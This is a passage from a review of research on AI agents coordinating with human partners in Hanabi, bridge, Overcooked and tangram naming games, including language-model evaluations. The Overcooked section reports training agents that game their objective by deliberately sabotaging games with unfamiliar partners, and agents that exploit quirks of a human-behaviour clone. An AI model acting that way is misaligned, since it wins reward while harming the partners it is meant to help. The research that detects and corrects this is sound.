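On each measure, the agent that had prepared for that kind of partner scored highest. Even the agent that trained with an improving partner did slightly better with WBridge5 than a second copy of WBridge5 did. Lockhart and colleagues think this is because the agent started from the same system and changed only gradually.

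In the test with a person, one of the researchers, an expert player, played 32 deals. The expert played each deal eight times, once in each seat with the fixed-partner agent and once in each seat with WBridge5, without knowing at the start of a deal which program was the partner. The agent did better than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs per deal, with a standard error of 0.76. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 2.5 IMPs, so the test doesn't establish that the agent was a better partner.

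Afterwards, the expert reported that the agent had kept to the system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement. The agent preferred simple, direct auctions, which leave less room for partners to interpret a bid differently. But the expert had been told to bid the same system, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would play with someone who used a different one. Lockhart and colleagues write that their method needs records in which everybody uses the same conventions.

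### Human-regularized search in Hanabi

Records from Board Game Arena don't meet that condition, because the site's Hanabi players don't share a single set of conventions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, still trained a clone on about 235,000 of the site's two-player games. It predicted 63.6% of people's moves in games it hadn't seen.

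The researchers wanted an agent that searches for better moves without drifting too far from what people do. They used a rule that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced. Write *t*(*a*) for the probability that the human model gives to move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the score that search expects after it. The agent chooses the move with probability

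*P*(*a*) = *t*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / Σ *t*(*b*) exp(*Q*(*b*)/λ),

where the sum runs over every available move *b*. The number λ sets how much the human model counts. When λ is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the move with the highest expected score. When λ is very large, it plays like the human model. At any setting, it never makes a move that the human model gives no chance at all.

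Suppose people make the first of two moves 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so *t* = (0.9, 0.1). Search expects 1 more point from the first move and 2 from the second, so *Q* = (1, 2). At λ = 0.5, the weights are

0.9 × exp(2) = 6.65 and 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46,

and the agent makes the better move with probability 5.46/(6.65 + 5.46), or about 45%. At λ = 2, the weights are 0.9 × exp(0.5) = 1.48 and 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.27, and the probability falls to about 15%.

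In cooperative games, Jacob and colleagues got better results from a variant that always makes the move with the largest weight. In the example, this variant makes the usual move at both settings. It would switch to the unusual move only for a gain of more than λ ln 9, which is 1.1 points at λ = 0.5 and 4.4 points at λ = 2. Human-regularized search requires a larger gain for a stranger move, whereas the 2019 search agent departed from its blueprint for any gain above 0.05 points, however strange the move would have looked to its partner.

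Hu and colleagues used the rule three times.

1. **Improve the human model.** A clone often plays worse than the people it learned from. The researchers had clones play 250,000 games using regularized search, with λ varying around 1, 2, 5 or 10 to imitate players of different strengths. They then trained a new model on these games. Two copies of the original clone averaged 19.72 points, while two copies of the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on the setting.
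2. **Train a partner for it.** An agent learned by reinforcement learning to play with the improved model. A small λ of 0.1 pushed it towards human moves when its options were almost equally good.
3. **Search during the game.** The finished agent checks its moves by simulation, assuming that the other player acts like the human model. With λ at 2, it keeps to what it learned in the second step unless another move looks much better. This is meant to catch serious mistakes in situations that didn't come up in training.

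The baseline agent was trained in the ordinary way with the original clone, as in Carroll's experiment, and averaged 23.19 points with it. Hu and colleagues thought this score suspiciously high for such a weak partner, and took it as a sign that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's quirks.

For the first test, the researchers recruited 56 people from board-game forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each was due to play one game with the baseline, one with the regularized agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The researchers hid everyone's identity and made the agents pause before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal them as machines. Players could not discuss conventions. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

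| Participants | With a human expert | With the baseline | With the regularized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents had higher average scores than the human experts when partnered with this mixed group, but the evidence for an advantage is weak. The regularized agent led the experts by 2.6 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if the games are treated as independent. The two agents did not differ significantly from each other.

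Experts averaged 23.14 when playing with one another, well above either agent's score with them. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable to one another because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Experts also tend to play on other sites, so the training data included few of their games.

In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with the regularized agent and 21.21 with the baseline (*p* = 0.097), and had perfect scores in 32% of games with the regularized agent and 23% with the baseline (*p* = 0.058). These results suggest that regularization helps, but they aren't conclusive. The researchers couldn't run enough games to test the three steps separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

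### Is accurate prediction enough?

None of these agents has to work out why people do what they do, which suggests an objection to the whole argument about theory of mind. If a machine can predict what its partner will do, it can work out its own best move, and knowing the partner's reasons would add nothing.

The Hanabi results give the objection some support, although the groups were small and experts rarely play this version of the game with strangers. The human experts presumably had a theory of mind, but they averaged 9.12 points with beginners, while the agents, which had learned from thousands of ordinary games, averaged more than 14.

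The objection is also correct in principle. An agent with a perfect model of how its partner will respond to every possible move could calculate the best policy. But designers have to get the model from records, which don't cover every possible move.

#### Situations missing from the data

An agent that searches for good moves will steer towards situations in which its partner model predicts good results, including those in which the model is wrong. Lockhart and colleagues quote a warning about this from Matthew Ginsberg, who had built an earlier bridge program. In his example, a gap in the program's database makes it always predict a foolish reply to the rare bid of seven diamonds. A program that followed the database directly would seldom make that bid, but one that searches will make it often, because the database wrongly predicts that opponents will blunder.

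Lockhart's team met the same problem. When the agent's search used the imitation of WBridge5 to predict its opponents' bids, the imitation was right 93.9% of the time, but the agent learned to beat only the imitation and not WBridge5. A predictor's average accuracy on old records is a poor guide to its accuracy in the unusual positions that a search will select.

Small errors can also build up. One wrong prediction may lead to a situation less like the training data, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the interaction's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

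Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared prediction with a simple theory of mind in a driving simulation. A robot car is in the middle lane, slightly ahead of a human driver, and trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. The robot does best by merging in front of the human in the left lane, but it will do this only if it can predict that the human will make room.

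One version of the robot used a neural network to predict the human's driving from past behaviour and the robot's own plan. The other assumed the human had aims, such as making progress and avoiding a crash, and used the data only to estimate how much each mattered. The second version needed far less data. The neural network trained on earlier recordings didn't improve even with a lot of data, because the recordings didn't show how the human would respond to this manoeuvre. It did well only when the researchers added examples in which the robot was already driving optimally.

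This is the most direct evidence here that modelling a partner's aims helps a machine predict unfamiliar responses. But the "human" was a program, and in the main comparison it pursued exactly the kinds of aims the theory-of-mind robot assumed. When Swamy and colleagues made these assumptions false, the robot still drove surprisingly well, partly because its wrong predictions happened to lead to good plans.

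#### Partners with other conventions

A clone trained on many people learns their average behavior, which may not match how any of them plays. Take the earlier example in which an agent holds hand A or hand B, a safe move is worth half a point, and a risky play gains a point in A and loses one in B. Suppose half of the agent's partners hint red only for A, and the other half only for B. An accurate clone of this population hints red half the time for either hand, so the agent learns nothing from the hint and makes the safe move. If it knew which convention its partner followed, it would average 0.75 points.

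A defender of prediction can reply that the model should also consider what its current partner has done so far. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni built such an agent for Overcooked in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (2022). They grouped Carroll's recordings of human pairs by how the pairs divided and ordered the work, and trained a separate policy for each group. During a game, the agent gives more weight to the policies that better predict the person's recent actions.

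In games with 125 people, teams with this agent served significantly more soups in two of the five kitchens than teams with an agent trained with a single clone. The difference was not significant in the other three kitchens. People preferred the single-clone agent in the ring kitchen.

The agent can match only strategies that appear in its recordings, and people's behaviour doesn't always fit a known type. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with an agent that had trained with partners following deliberately different conventions. Of the 5,000 situations the agent met with them in the ring kitchen, only 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. It was still the only one of four agents to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner.

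People may also want something that none of the training partners wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse's method, with partners that all made onion soup, ignored what the person was doing and added onions to the tomatoes, which produced soups worth nothing. Someone who considered why their partner kept fetching tomatoes would have recognized the preference after a trip or two.

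Designers can add such partners to the training set, or combine simulated partners with the few human records they have. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does the latter by training a model on simulated partners and then adjusting it with a small amount of human data. Both approaches depend on someone anticipating the kinds of partner the agent will meet.

#### Partners who respond to the machine

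Recordings of people playing with each other don't show how people behave with a machine. Carroll's clones stayed fixed during training, so the human-aware agent couldn't learn that people would adapt to it. Training didn't reward it for behaviour that people could easily learn, or teach it to expect someone to step aside after a few collisions. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent, retraining the clone on them and repeating the process.

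A partner's response may also depend on what they think the agent is doing. Hu and colleagues worry that an agent trained with an ordinary clone will develop strange strategies, and that people will abandon their usual habits or even quit because the agent seems to make no sense. Any prediction based on those habits would then be wrong. Regularization reduces this risk by keeping the agent's behaviour close to what people are used to, but it doesn't predict how they would respond to unfamiliar behaviour.

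A good enough predictor would handle all of these cases, but it would have to model how a partner's behaviour depends on their aims, their conventions and their opinion of the agent. There would then be little difference between predicting people and understanding them. For ordinary Hanabi players in a first game, current evidence favours the objection, because agents did well with a statistical model of human moves. The objection is much less convincing for partners who differ from those in the records.

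### The cost of misjudging the human

A machine that reasons about people's intentions can also get them wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied assistants that learn what a person wants by watching them. The person may be acting literally, simply pursuing their own aim, or teaching, choosing actions that make the aim clear to the assistant.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone acting literally is equally likely to take either route, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of people take the pavement.

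Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is acting literally, the probability that the grass is allowed becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If the robot assumes that the person is teaching, it assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were. If the person was just walking home, the robot has ruled out the grass without good reason. A robot that doesn't assume teaching, when the person is in fact a teacher, is only less certain than it could be. A Hanabi player makes the first, more serious mistake if he takes his partner's silence to mean that his oldest card is safe to discard, when she doesn't know the convention.

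Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake is never less costly on average than the second. Write *U*(human, robot) for the average result, with *L* for a literal human or a robot that expects one, and *T* for a teacher or a robot that expects one. Then

*U*(*T*, *T*) ≥ *U*(*T*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *T*).

The first inequality holds because a robot that expects a teacher is the best possible partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because a literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human. The same proof works one level up, for example when a robot expects a person to teach a robot that expects teaching. A robot that reads one level too much into someone's actions therefore does at least as badly as one that reads one level too little.

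To test this with real behaviour, they used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Some colours lost them points and others were safe. In half the conditions, people only had to score points, and in the other half they were also rewarded for what a learner could pick up from watching them. The robots had to work out from each person's path which colours were safe.

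As the proof implies, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal-minded robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal-minded robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. One reason is that people vary. Among those asked to teach, the model of a teacher was a better fit than the literal model for only 70%. In simulations, this much variation lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by about ten percentage points but hardly affected the literal-minded robot. The variation didn't explain the whole gap, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

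Giving the robot a more accurate model of human behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small mathematical example, which could describe nine cooks. Of the three who want onion soup, two fetch an onion first and one fetches a dish. Of the six who want tomato soup, four fetch a tomato first and two fetch a dish. An accurate model predicts that either kind of cook fetches a dish first a third of the time, while an inaccurate one predicts that tomato cooks do so two-thirds of the time.

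The accurate model makes the nine recorded actions four times as probable as the inaccurate one does, but it is worse at inferring what the cooks wanted. If an assistant starts with even odds on the two soups and sees a cook fetch a dish, the odds stay even under the accurate model, while the inaccurate one raises the probability of tomato soup to two-thirds. That happens to be right, because two of the three cooks who fetched a dish wanted tomato. Over all nine cooks, the inaccurate model gives their true aims a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate one.

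The accurate model does worse only because the assistant starts with the wrong odds for each soup. Twice as many cooks want tomato soup as onion soup, and an assistant that knew this would do as well with the accurate model as it did with the inaccurate one. It would need to know both how common each aim is and how people act on it, and records of actions alone may not reveal both. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simpler robots that people can easily teach than to give robots more elaborate assumptions about people.

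## Forming conventions with a new partner during play

Partners who meet more than once can learn each other's habits as they go and settle on conventions that neither had at the start, so they don't have to depend on records of how other people behave. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people do this, often by asking them to describe odd shapes to each other.

### Naming the same shapes again and again

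In a repeated reference game, two people look at the same set of pictures. These are often tangrams, figures made of simple geometric pieces that vaguely suggest a person or an object. One player describes a picture and the other tries to pick it out. The pair then go through the same pictures several more times.

*From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of these experiments. A speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". Within three to six repetitions she may say only "martini", and her partner still picks the right figure. People who didn't hear the earlier rounds often can't tell which figure she means. "Wire stand" would have worked too if both players had kept to it, so "martini" is a convention in Lewis's sense.

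Practice alone doesn't make the descriptions shorter. When people repeatedly described the same figures for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later, they used as many words as before, and sometimes more. With a real partner, speakers shorten their descriptions even if the partner can't reply, provided they find out whether the partner chose correctly. If they learn that the partner keeps making mistakes, they go on using long descriptions.

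The short names are also specific to each pair. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions. Yet people can't start from nothing with every stranger, or a community would never come to share any names.

### Beliefs about a partner and about people in general

Hawkins and colleagues explain both facts with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which people hold beliefs as probabilities at two levels and revise them by Bayes' rule. The lower level covers what the current partner means by each word, and the upper level covers how people in the community use words, including how much they differ from one another.

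Write φ for the partner's vocabulary, Θ for the community's habits and *D* for everything that has happened with this partner. Then

*P*(φ, Θ | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | φ) *P*(φ | Θ) *P*(Θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Beliefs about the community, *P*(Θ), supply the expectations about a new partner, *P*(φ | Θ). The partner's behaviour then changes the beliefs at both levels. Unlike the 2019 Hanabi search agent, which took its partner's convention as known, people in this model have to work the convention out.

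Suppose a speaker wants her partner to pick the first of two figures, and can call it "skater", "kicker" or both. She thinks each word has a 0.55 chance of meaning the first figure to him and a 0.45 chance of meaning the second. If she uses both words and he thinks they mean different figures, he ignores them and guesses.

| What the words mean to him | Her belief beforehand | Chance that he picks the first figure | Her belief after he picks it |
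|---|---|---|---|
| Both mean the first figure | 0.3025 | 1 | 0.55 |
| They conflict | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both mean the second figure | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.55. The probability that "skater" means the first figure to him is now 0.55 plus half of 0.45, or 0.775. It would rise to about 0.85 after a second success with both words and 0.92 after a third.

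The table also shows why she starts with two words. He has a 0.55 chance of choosing correctly whether she uses one word or both. But one word has a 0.45 chance of making him confidently wrong, and two words have only a 0.20 chance. The model values a description at

(1 − *w*) log *L* − *w* × (number of words),

where *L* is the probability that the listener gives to the right figure and *w* sets the cost of a word. The logarithm makes a confident mistake much worse than an honest guess. As she becomes surer of him, the second word protects her against less and less, until it isn't worth saying. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description shrank from about 1.5 words to about one within six repetitions.

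The upper level changes more slowly. Suppose the speaker thinks it equally likely that "skater" is a common name for the figure, which 90% of people would understand, or a matter of taste, which only 50% would. She therefore expects 70% of strangers to understand it. If her first partner does, the probability that it is a common name becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

She can now be sure that this partner understands the word, but she expects only 76% of other people to understand it. Two more partners who understand it would raise this to 84%. The model therefore predicts that she will go back to a longer description with her second partner, but that her opening descriptions will get shorter with each new partner.

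In an experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, 92 people played in groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, naming the same four tangrams four times with each partner. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first descriptions for each new partner were shorter than those for the one before. A model with a single set of beliefs for everyone doesn't predict that descriptions get longer when the partner changes. A model that starts afresh with each partner does, but it doesn't predict that the first descriptions get shorter from one partner to the next.

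Hawkins and colleagues argue that getting better at describing tangrams doesn't by itself explain the shorter openings. Members of a group increasingly used the same words even when they weren't playing together, while different groups settled on different words. General practice wouldn't produce that pattern, though the experiment had no separate control for practice.

### When the partner is a language model

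Language models learn to predict text and readily continue patterns in what they have just read, so one might expect them to do well at this game. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and pairs of one person and one model.

Each pair named ten tangrams five times, taking turns describing and choosing. After every turn, both partners saw the correct figure and the one the chooser had picked. The model received the same instructions as the people, plus directions for formatting its answers. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. The researchers recruited 168 students and kept data from 109, since the other 59 didn't finish, in some cases because a partner disconnected.

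Jones and colleagues measured how often the partner chose correctly, how many words the descriptions contained, and how much of the wording carried over from one round to the next. They calculated the last by dividing the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Leaping dancer" and "dancer" share one of two distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5.

| Pair | Correct choices, first to last round | Words per description | Word overlap |
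|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and about twice the human pairs' by the end |
| A person and a model | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Pairs of models had already reached 99% by the fourth round without shortening their descriptions. Jones and colleagues point out that producing words takes a model no effort. The low score in the first round suggests that the copies didn't understand each other perfectly from the start, so they had to work out their descriptions together.

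Pairs of a person and a model did worse than pairs of people on every measure. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, whereas the model described the figures' geometry. By an automated count, 68% of descriptions between people used only analogies, compared with 5% between models. People often proposed short names that the model didn't adopt. They also wrote longer descriptions for the model than for other people. In most combinations of describer and partner, players reused more of a description's words if it had worked the last time, but there was no clear sign of this when the model described figures to a person.

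People rated human partners as more helpful and more adaptable than the model, and as better at taking their perspective and using the pair's shared experience. Of the people paired with the model, 83% thought it was an AI.

#### An attempt to fix it

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the model's style was the whole problem. They told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They adjusted these instructions in games between copies of the model until the descriptions resembled human ones. They then ran 39 sessions with the new instructions, 39 with the old ones and 32 between people.

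The new instructions made descriptions in mixed pairs as short as those between people, improved accuracy slightly (*p* = 0.04), and led the model to reuse more words after a success. About 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the old instructions. But mixed pairs still chose correctly much less often than human pairs (*p* < 0.001) and carried over fewer words (*p* = 0.004). Under the same instructions, copies of the model did very well together and also kept their descriptions short.

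Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to see the figures in compatible ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two people see them in compatible ways, as do two copies of a model. The ability to form conventions may therefore be a property of a pair rather than of an individual.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. For example, the model may just have been poor at recognizing what people saw in the pictures. The games between models were also self-play, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would do as well with a model from another company. Mixed pairs did improve in the first experiment. Their accuracy rose by about 16 points, compared with 12 for human pairs, though human pairs had less room to improve.

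Jones and colleagues also describe two related studies. Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that neither mixed pairs nor pairs of models formed conventions in a game about pictures of baskets, though one partner did all the describing in that game. Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) found that models that could see images formed conventions with human listeners after being trained to be both understood and brief. This suggests training can overcome some of the difficulty, at least for a model that only has to speak.

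### Separating the rules from the partner

The hierarchical model is hard to use outside small games. If each of two words can mean one of two figures, there are four possible vocabularies, but with ten words and ten figures there are ten billion. Designers of game-playing agents have therefore looked for ways to adapt that need less computation.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, start from the observation that a basketball player who joins a new team must learn its signals but doesn't have to relearn how to dribble. They split an agent's policy into two neural networks, one for the rules of the task and one for the partner. The agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

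π(*a* | *s*) = *g*(*a* | *s*) *p*(*a* | *z*) / *Z*.

Here *g* comes from the rules network, *p* comes from the partner network, *z* is the rules network's summary of the situation, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two players must pull the same one of four levers. In one situation only the first lever earns a reward, and in another both the second and the fourth do. The agent trains with many partners, using one rules network for all of them and a separate partner network for each. An extra training term pushes the rules network towards the average of the agent's best responses to these partners. In the first situation, the rules network therefore puts all its weight on the first lever. In the second, it puts half its weight on each rewarded lever if partners are evenly divided between them.

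When a new partner arrives, the agent starts a fresh partner network but keeps the rules network, so it doesn't have to relearn that the first and third levers are useless. If this partner keeps pulling the second lever, the new network might learn to give the second lever 0.9 and the fourth 0.1. Multiplying these by the 0.5 that the rules network gives each lever yields 0.45 and 0.05, so after normalizing, the agent pulls the second lever 90% of the time.

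Conventions can also carry over to new tasks. To test this in people, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs practise on one set of levers and then switch to another. The pairs coordinated much better on their first try when the two good levers were the same as in practice than when the combination was new.

The agents played with simulated partners, some of which copied the choices of people in that study. One test was a block puzzle. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, only Bob can see where a red and a blue block should go, but he can move only the red one. To show Alice where the blue block goes, he might first put the red block directly across from that spot, then move it to its own place later. An agent can reuse with any partner what it knows about placing its own block, but it has to learn the signal from each partner. In this puzzle, the lever game and a one-colour version of Hanabi, agents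 with separated networks generally adapted to new partners faster than agents without them.

Over repeated rounds, such an agent can learn which of several good options a partner favours by trial and error, using its scores. This process could frustrate a human partner, and someone has to tell the agent whom it is playing with. Shih and colleagues' formal model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict their choice in another. That would be a serious limitation with H-Group players, whose left-to-right rule applies to every hand. It may be less serious with strangers, since the people in the lever study often failed to coordinate on new combinations.

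### Preparing for many conventions

An agent does not need a new network for each partner if its training has already covered most of what partners do. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh take this approach in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, the study in which 25 people played Overcooked with an agent that had learned several conventions.

The researchers wanted conventions that differ in ways that matter. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot behave differently, but either could replace the other without harm. The method therefore trains each new convention to score well with its own copy and badly with earlier ones. It maximizes

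*J*(π, π) − α*J*(π, π\*) + β*M*(π, π\*),

where *J* is the team's expected score, π is the new convention and π\* is the earlier convention that works best with it. The numbers α and β set how much the other two terms count, and *M* is a correction.

The correction is necessary because agents can cheat. A cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start and wait to see whether its partner picks it up. A copy of the cook will pick it up, and the two then cook normally. Any other partner will ignore the plate, and the cook then ruins the game. The two conventions therefore score badly together, which is what the training rewards, even though both may divide up the cooking in the same way.

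To prevent such sabotage, some training games begin by randomly mixing moves played with a copy of the agent and moves played with a different partner. At a random moment, without warning, the agent returns to playing with its copy and has to score well from the current state of the game. A cook who started to sabotage the game after seeing an untouched plate would now lose points.

In a simpler game, two players on a line try to land on the same spot. Without the correction, agents deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with partners who used the other convention. With a moderate correction, they never did, and they got a perfect score when paired with copies of themselves. When the correction was too strong, agents sometimes relearned the old convention instead of a new one.

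The final Overcooked agent learned from eight conventions. In the ring kitchen, people paired with it averaged 3.68, compared with 3.25 with an expert human partner, 2.48 with an agent trained without the correction, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. One participant wrote that the agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future".

The agent chooses its moves from the current state of the kitchen and doesn't build a model of its partner. If someone approaches from the left, it can respond as it would to a partner who always walks that way, but it won't expect them to do so next time. This may have been an advantage, because nobody in the study followed a single convention throughout. Sarkar and colleagues leave it to future work to build an agent that uses the history of its games with a person.

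Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play with 96 saved versions of self-play agents. Its neural network carries information forward from earlier in the game, so it could in principle detect that a partner is slow or keeps using one pot, and adjust its play. Its training partners never changed in response to it, so the agent had to do all the adapting.

Its behaviour with people was flexible. It used the two pots in a kitchen almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

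But we can't tell how much of this came from memory, because Strouse and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a version that had none. A cook without memory who uses whichever pot is free will also use both. Each game with a person lasted only a minute, and participants met a shuffled series of agents, so pairs had little time to develop habits. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used a similar design, in which 40 people each played six rounds, with a different agent every time. Such experiments are good tests of how an agent plays with someone new, but they can't show whether a pair improves over repeated games.

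What the agent can recognize also depends on its training partners. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of partners. The method also assumes that everyone wants the same known reward, so the agent isn't built to learn what a particular person prefers.

### Does adapting require understanding the partner's reasons?

Shih's partner network learns a partner's habits without a theory of mind, much like the friends who chose a restaurant by keeping a tally. Shih and colleagues took this approach partly because it quickly becomes too much computation to model everything a partner might believe.

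In Jones and colleagues' experiment, pairs made up of a person and a language model did worse than pairs of models. This is some evidence that forming conventions doesn't depend mainly on reasoning about what others think. People have done better than language models on an earlier test of that ability, so the mixed pairs should have had an advantage if it mattered most. But people's skill may be of little use with a partner that interprets the figures so differently, and Jones and colleagues leave open whether the models were reasoning about each other.

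Hawkins and colleagues argue that mechanisms simpler than reasoning about the listener don't explain what people do in the naming game. One candidate is priming, the tendency to repeat what one has just heard or said. Another is a rule that makes a description more likely to be reused whenever it has worked. Either should lead people to repeat a successful long description, but people shorten it. Neither easily explains why they lengthen it again for a newcomer. A speaker who thinks about what her listener understands would shorten the description for a familiar partner and lengthen it for a new one. Hawkins and colleagues accept that priming may still play a part, and that more sophisticated forms of learning from success might account for the results.

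Asking why a partner chose a word also lets a listener learn from words she didn't use. Suppose there are two figures and two words, "skater" and "bird", and he has no idea which word means which figure to her. She says "skater" for the first figure. If "skater" means the first figure to her and "bird" the second, she was certain to say it. If both words mean the same figure to her, she had an even chance of saying it. If the meanings are the other way round, she would not have said it. The probability that "bird" means the second figure to her is therefore

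(1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.75.

It was 0.5 before, and nobody has said "bird" yet. A listener who only counted how she used each word would have learned nothing about that word.

People's conventions reflect what speakers need to distinguish. In another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs named coloured and patterned shapes with made-up words. Some pairs only had to tell, for example, a blue square from a red one, while others had to tell apart two shades of blue. The first group typically ended up with four general words, and the second with eight specific ones. The hierarchical model predicts this difference because its listeners assume that speakers choose words to be informative.

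However, Hawkins and colleagues point out that an agent following a simple rule can get a similar effect. After each success, the agent strengthens the link between the word and the object, and weakens the word's links to other objects and the object's links to other words. It would also conclude that "bird" probably means the other figure, without considering why anyone said "skater". Eger's agent likewise used a fixed rule to predict how people respond to hints.

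Even in the hierarchical model, the speaker only imagines a listener who takes words literally, and the listener only imagines such a speaker. Hawkins and colleagues found that they could reproduce people's behavior without deeper levels, so the naming game seems to require much less reasoning about a partner than a finesse in Hanabi does.

None of these studies had people play with two agents that differed only in whether they modelled a partner's reasons, so the question remains open. The answer probably depends on the habit. To keep calling a figure "martini", a partner only has to remember what worked. Memory would probably help less, at least at first, with a partner who wants something unfamiliar, like the Overcooked player who disliked onions.

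## Language models as Hanabi partners

A language model can learn a group's conventions before its first game, because its training text almost certainly includes strategy guides like the H-Group's. Most of the agents described so far had to invent their conventions, copy them from game records or work them out with a partner. A language model may state a convention correctly and still be unable to tell whether its partner follows it. Its games therefore help researchers distinguish knowing a convention from using it with a particular partner.

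### Seventeen models and three prompts

In January 2026, Ramesh and colleagues reported what they called the largest evaluation of language models in Hanabi to date, covering 17 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each team had two to five players, all copies of the same model, and each model generally played ten fixed shuffles per team size.

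The researchers wrote three prompts, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories, that gave the models different amounts of help.

- **Watson** describes the stacks, the discards, the teammates' cards and what each hint directly said.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and ranks that each card could still have, given the hints so far. It also offers strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
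- **Mycroft** removes the lists. The model writes down what it thinks every player knows about their own cards, and gets these notes back on its next turn.

The Watson and Sherlock prompts include general advice, such as saving the 5s, but not conventions like the finesse. Any model that used such a convention had to know it from training or work it out.

Reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others fewer than 10. With the Sherlock prompt, the best models averaged between 15 and 18. Grok-3-mini, for example, scored 18.0 in teams of three and 17.4 in teams of four. The same prompt lowered most other models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points on average, and the full-sized Grok-3, which isn't a reasoning model, lost 3.9.

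The lists of possible cards may not explain the improvement. In a smaller test, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which included such lists, and 15.4 after the researchers removed the lists. It averaged 16.1 with the Sherlock prompt and 12.2 with the Watson prompt.

Models scored lower with the Mycroft prompt, which made them keep their own notes, than with the Sherlock prompt. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade the notes from some of these games against the true record. It rated Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 overall and o4-mini's 0.25. Mistakes in the notes make conventions hard to use, because a player who has lost track of what her partner knows can't predict how he will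 read a hint.

### People and earlier agents

Ramesh and colleagues used records of 80,699 games from the website BoardGameGeek to compare the models with human players. They place the reasoning models at about the 75th percentile of human players in one passage, but only at the lower quartile, below the median, in another. The lower placement is more plausible, since they also report that experienced players score about 18 to 23.

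The models also scored lower than agents built for the game. One of these, a text-based agent called R3D2, averages at least 20 points in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. The gap may be larger than the scores show, because teams of language models kept their points when they lost all their lives, whereas earlier researchers usually scored such games as zero.

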